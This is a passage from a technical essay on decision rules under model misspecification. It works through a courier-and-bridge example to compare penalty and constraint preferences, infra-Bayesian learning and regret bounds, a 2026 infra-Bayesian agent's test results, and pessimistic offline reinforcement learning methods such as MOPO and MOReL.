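V(cross) = −λ ln( 0.25 + 0.75 e^(−10/λ) )

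| λ | Chance of an open bridge that the adversary picks | Value of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 7.40 | Bridge |
| 50 | 0.71 | 7.31 | Bridge |
| 20 | 0.65 | 6.99 | Ring road |
| 10 | 0.52 | 6.43 | Ring road |

*Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), a set of slides by Hansen and Sargent, describes an alternative that limits the divergence instead of penalizing it. Every plan is then judged against the same set of models. In the courier example, any limit above 0.0064 allows chances below 0.70, so the courier chooses the ring road.

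Neither number has a natural value, but the data can guide the choice. At λ = 20 the adversary picks a chance of about 0.65, and the courier needs about 120 trips to tell 0.65 from 0.75. It is therefore reasonable to fear a chance of 0.65 after twenty trips, but after two thousand it is reasonable only if the courier expects the bridge to behave differently in future.

### What the axioms assume

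Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine the set with the penalty. The agent has a set Q of *structured* models, which have a scientific theory or other substantive reason behind them. All other distributions are *unstructured*, and the agent uses them only to guard against errors in Q. It values an act f at

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

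where u is utility and c(p, q) measures how far p is from q. If c is λ times the divergence, the agent can apply the penalty formula to each structured model in turn and take the lowest result. If any departure from Q has an infinite cost, the rule becomes maximin over Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe such an agent as *misspecification neutral*. It is cautious about which of its models is right, but it makes no allowance for all of them being wrong.

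Suppose engineers' models put the chance that the bridge is open between 0.72 and 0.90. Under maximin, crossing is worth 7.2, so a neutral courier crosses. With λ = 20, that value drops to 6.66, and the courier takes the ring road.

The axioms concern two rankings, the agent's considered ranking and the one that guides its choices. The considered ranking puts one act above another only if every structured model, with its penalty, supports this. Here crossing is worth 8.74 under the model with 0.90 and 6.66 under the model with 0.72, and it beats the ring road under only the first. The courier still has to choose. Under an axiom named *caution*, the agent takes a sure act over an uncertain one unless the considered ranking supports the uncertain act. The theory therefore assumes caution rather than deriving it, and a reader who prefers to average across the models can reject that axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio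 and colleagues also develop a more general criterion that includes a Bayesian version.

Dividing every reward by ten can change the choice under the penalty rule, though it never does under maximin. With a reference chance of 0.75 and λ = 10, a courier takes the ring road when the rewards are 10 and 7, but crosses when they are 1 and 0.7, because crossing is then worth 0.74. A λ chosen for decisions about parcels may therefore be badly wrong for a decision about lives. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that a stronger independence axiom, which rules out reversals like the courier's, would force the agent to be misspecification neutral.

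### Hypotheses about part of the world

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't include the true world. Its hypotheses, called *laws*, may constrain only part of the world, and the agent assumes the worst about the rest.

An example adapted from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows what an incomplete model can achieve. Suppose the days are numbered and the bridge is open only on days divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 4, 9 or 25. No deterministic model with finitely many states reproduces this pattern exactly. But a small agent can hold the law "the bridge is open on every fourth and every ninth day" and make no prediction for other days. If it crosses on the days the law covers and otherwise takes the ring road, it is guaranteed an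 average of 8. An agent that knew the full rule would average 8.18. A courier who assumes the bridge is equally likely to be open every day estimates that probability at about 0.39, stays on the ring road and gets 7.

A thought experiment known as Dutch-booking Bayesians gives a reason for leaving some things open. A *Dutch book* is a series of bets that look acceptable but lose money overall. Bob faces two yes-or-no questions and considers both answers to each equally likely. Omega, who knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets, decides which question to ask. Bob wins 1.10 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong, so he expects to gain 0.05 and bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. His average result is

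0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set that contains every way Omega might choose the questions. Every bet loses under some distribution in the set, so she declines to bet and gets 0.

Bob loses because he assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with his mistakes. A Bayesian who treated betting as an option with an unknown average payoff would also learn to decline, after losing a few rounds. Ingrid avoids those losses by declining from the start, but she also declines when someone chooses the questions at random, and then she gives up 0.05 per round.

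### Keeping to a plan after new evidence

An agent that judges options by their worst case can abandon its own plan if it applies Bayes' rule separately to each distribution. Suppose the courier does other work that always pays 10 on clear mornings, and chooses between the bridge and the ring road only in fog. The credal set contains two models and their mixtures. Under model A, the probability of fog is 0.2, and the bridge has a 0.60 chance of being open in fog. Under model B, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.90.

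| Plan for fog | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Ring road | 9.4 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

Before looking outside, the courier plans to cross if there is fog. The morning is foggy. After updating by Bayes' rule, the chance is 0.60 under A and 0.90 under B, so the worst case for crossing is now 6. The courier therefore switches to the ring road, even though the original plan was made for a foggy morning.

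Infra-Bayesian updating prevents the switch by attaching a weight w and an offset b to each distribution μ. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain that the agent values a plan at

w E_μ[reward] + b

When an observation rules out some histories, the agent multiplies w by the probability that μ gave to the observation, and adds to b the expected reward from those histories. In fog, model A gets a weight of 0.2 and an offset of 8, and model B gets a weight of 0.8 and an offset of 2. These weights and offsets give the same values as the table, so the courier still crosses. The agent then rescales all the values together, which doesn't change their order.

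One can object that the courier now crosses partly because of the benefit crossing would have had on clear mornings. An employer who cares only about today's parcel might prefer the ring road. The rule suits an agent that wants its plan to do well as a whole.

### Does assuming the worst paralyse the agent?

Assuming the worst can make an agent too cautious, because any action might lead to disaster. Disasters that would strike whatever the agent does don't affect its choice, since they lower the value of every option equally. But a courier who can never rule out a collapse will never cross a bridge. Even the courier with a range of 0.60 to 0.90 will always take the ring road if the range never narrows.

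Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and still learns which hypotheses hold. Suppose the courier's laws are "the chance is at least 0.60 every day", "at least 0.65" and so on up to 0.90. If the true chance is 0.85, the law "at least 0.85" is true and guarantees 8.5 for crossing. Appel and Kosoy measure *regret* against such guarantees. For a law M and T rounds, regret is

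T × (best reward that M guarantees per round) − (expected total reward)

in the worst environment that M allows. Several laws can be true at once. If average regret falls to zero for every law on the list, the agent ends up with at least the highest guarantee that any true law provides. The courier then gets 8.5 per trip in the long run, and the cost of 1.5 per trip disappears.

The reply works, but an infra-Bayesian agent's caution then depends on which laws are on its list, how much each one leaves open, and their prior weights. Suppose the courier has only the laws "at least 0.60", with weight w, and "at least 0.85", with weight 1 − w. The agent averages their worst cases using these weights, so crossing is worth 6w + 8.5(1 − w), which is more than 7 only if w is below 0.6.

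Learning can also take a long time. The courier needed about 1,200 trips without an accident before the bridge looked safe enough. If a single accident ends all future rewards, the courier can't learn the accident rate by trial. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* acknowledges that neither theory accounts well for irreversible mistakes.

### How quickly such an agent can learn

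Appel and Kosoy bound how slowly regret can grow by extending the *decision-estimation coefficient*. This is roughly the loss an agent can't avoid while it can't distinguish between models within a distance ε of its current estimate. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the agent can estimate well enough, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c less than 1. The upper and lower bounds don't match. For example, when the coefficient is proportional to √ε, regret grows at most like T^(3/4), ignoring the effect of estimation error, and at least roughly like T^(1/2).

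Appel and Kosoy's estimation method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. These bettors alone can't correct every overestimate. Suppose the true law is that the bridge is open with probability at least 0.70, the bridge is actually open 80% of the time, and the market forecasts 0.90. The forecast overvalues crossing, but it is consistent with the law, so the law's bettor gains nothing. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market's forecast of reward is too high.

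With probability at least 1 − δ, the total inaccuracy of a market with N hypotheses is at most ln(2N/δ). Inaccuracy is measured by squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 in each round, and is summed over all rounds. For a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 19, however long the agent runs.

For a robust Markov decision process with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T episodes, the new regret bound is about

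H √(S³AT)

ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). To reduce the average shortfall per episode to a tenth, an agent needs 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one. Appel and Kosoy also improve the bound for a problem that Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied, in which each option has its own unknown credal set. The regret there now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of its square.

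The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can match the new rate. Low regret is also of little use if the true laws guarantee only a small reward. Measuring regret against the best action in hindsight would be more demanding, but in some robust decision processes this regret has a lower bound that grows exponentially with episode length.

### The 2026 implementation

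Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes and are *stateless*, meaning that one choice doesn't change the situation for the next. The agent stores the corner points of its belief set, because the worst case always lies at a corner. It can average over some uncertainties using prior weights and take the worst case over others. At each step it evaluates a grid of candidate policies, follows the one with the best worst case and updates its beliefs.

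When its set contained only one distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four tests with two options, as the theory requires. In the next test, the chance of a reward changed every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second, which guarantees at least 0.4 on average. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one combination of extreme values, and some of these combinations favour the first option. Aryal and colleagues note that a uniform prior would also have led to the second option, so the test is stronger evidence against arbitrary certainty than against averaging over the possible values.

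The agent also solved a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the visible box and up to $10 in the closed one. It took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy beforehand, so it had nothing to learn.

A test with traps shows more about the downside of caution. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In *risky* worlds, the 0.7 option also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent averaged over which option was the 0.7 one but took the worst case over whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in this table always chose the option with the highest expected reward.

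| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here measures how far an agent falls short of the best policy for an agent that knows the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret equaled the loss from choosing the worse option 99 times.

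A less extreme Bayesian prior would probably have given much of the same protection. The reported losses fit a 1% risk of catastrophe per choice, which lowers the better-paying option's value by 10 in a risky world. If the agent thinks the world is risky with probability 0.04, that option is worth 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3, the same as the other option. A Bayesian agent that put the probability well above 4% would avoid the better-paying option at first, although safe experience could later lead the agent to choose it.

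### The case for a richer prior

Bayesians can therefore answer that the agent needs more hypotheses rather than a different decision rule. For the bridge that opens on days divisible by a square, a Bayesian can add the hypothesis "open every fourth day and every ninth day, and otherwise open with some constant chance". A courier who adds this hypothesis also gets 8 per trip.

The extreme version of this answer is AIXI's prior over all computable environments. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about a predictor with such a prior. If every second bit of a sequence is 1, the predictor learns this even when the bits in between follow no computable pattern. It is an open question whether the predictor still learns the right probability when those regular bits are slightly noisy. The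 predictor is also uncomputable, so a real agent has to use a smaller prior, and the theorem may not hold for a smaller prior.

Infra-Bayesian agents need a good list of hypotheses too. The same essay gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and assumes the worst about everything else. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. If none of its laws can account for so much good luck, its regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove. A commenter on the essay concedes that the bound allows this, but argues that an agent running a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if this might help under some plausible hypothesis. One proposed remedy is to add laws that limit how bad the rest of the world can be on average. According to the essay, the problem is that such a law has to specify a period, and the world may have runs of bad luck that last longer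 than any period on the list.

Some priors mislead both kinds of agent. In another of the essay's examples, the agent observes messages that promise a large future reward for accepting a loss now. If the only hypotheses that predict such messages also predict that the promises are true, both kinds of agent may keep accepting losses after several broken promises.

### Pessimism when the data are fixed

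An agent that learns from fixed records can't try an attractive action to see whether its model is right, so designers often build caution into the model itself. Two methods from 2020 set the pattern. MOPO subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − κ u(s, a)

Here u is the model's uncertainty, which MOPO estimates from an ensemble, and κ sets the degree of caution. MOReL uses disagreement within an ensemble to classify situation-action pairs as known or unknown, and treats every unknown pair as leading to a very low-reward state that the agent can't leave. Its degree of caution depends on the disagreement threshold and on how low that reward is. A shorter planning horizon also limits the damage from a poor model, but it discounts reliable and unreliable predictions alike.

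Penalties of this kind counteract the optimizer's curse, because they lower the estimates that are most likely to be far too high. They also discourage good actions that are rare in the data. Suppose the records contain twenty crossings, seventeen of them on an open bridge, and the true chance that the bridge is open is 0.85. The estimated value of crossing is 8.5, with a standard error of about 0.8. With κ = 2, the courier values crossing at 6.9, takes the ring road and loses an average of 1.5 per trip. No new crossings will correct this, because the data are fixed.

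The penalty fails in the other direction when the models share an error. The couriers with only summer data disagreed by just 0.01 or so about January, although they were all badly wrong. A disagreement of 0.01 is worth 0.1 in reward, so κ would have to exceed 5 to bring the value of crossing from 7.5 to below 7. But the couriers disagree just as little about summer, when crossing really is worth 7.5, so a penalty large enough to keep them off the bridge in January would also keep them off it in summer.

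More recent work moves away from a uniform penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces it with an average over plausible models. With seventeen successes in twenty and a uniform prior, averaging gives a 0.82 chance of success, so the courier crosses. Dual-Frontier (2026) subtracts its allowance for model error only from the predicted advantage of changing behaviour. Neither approach solves the January problem by itself. If every plausible model leaves out the season, their average does too, and an allowance that the courier calibrates on summer trips will be too small for winter.
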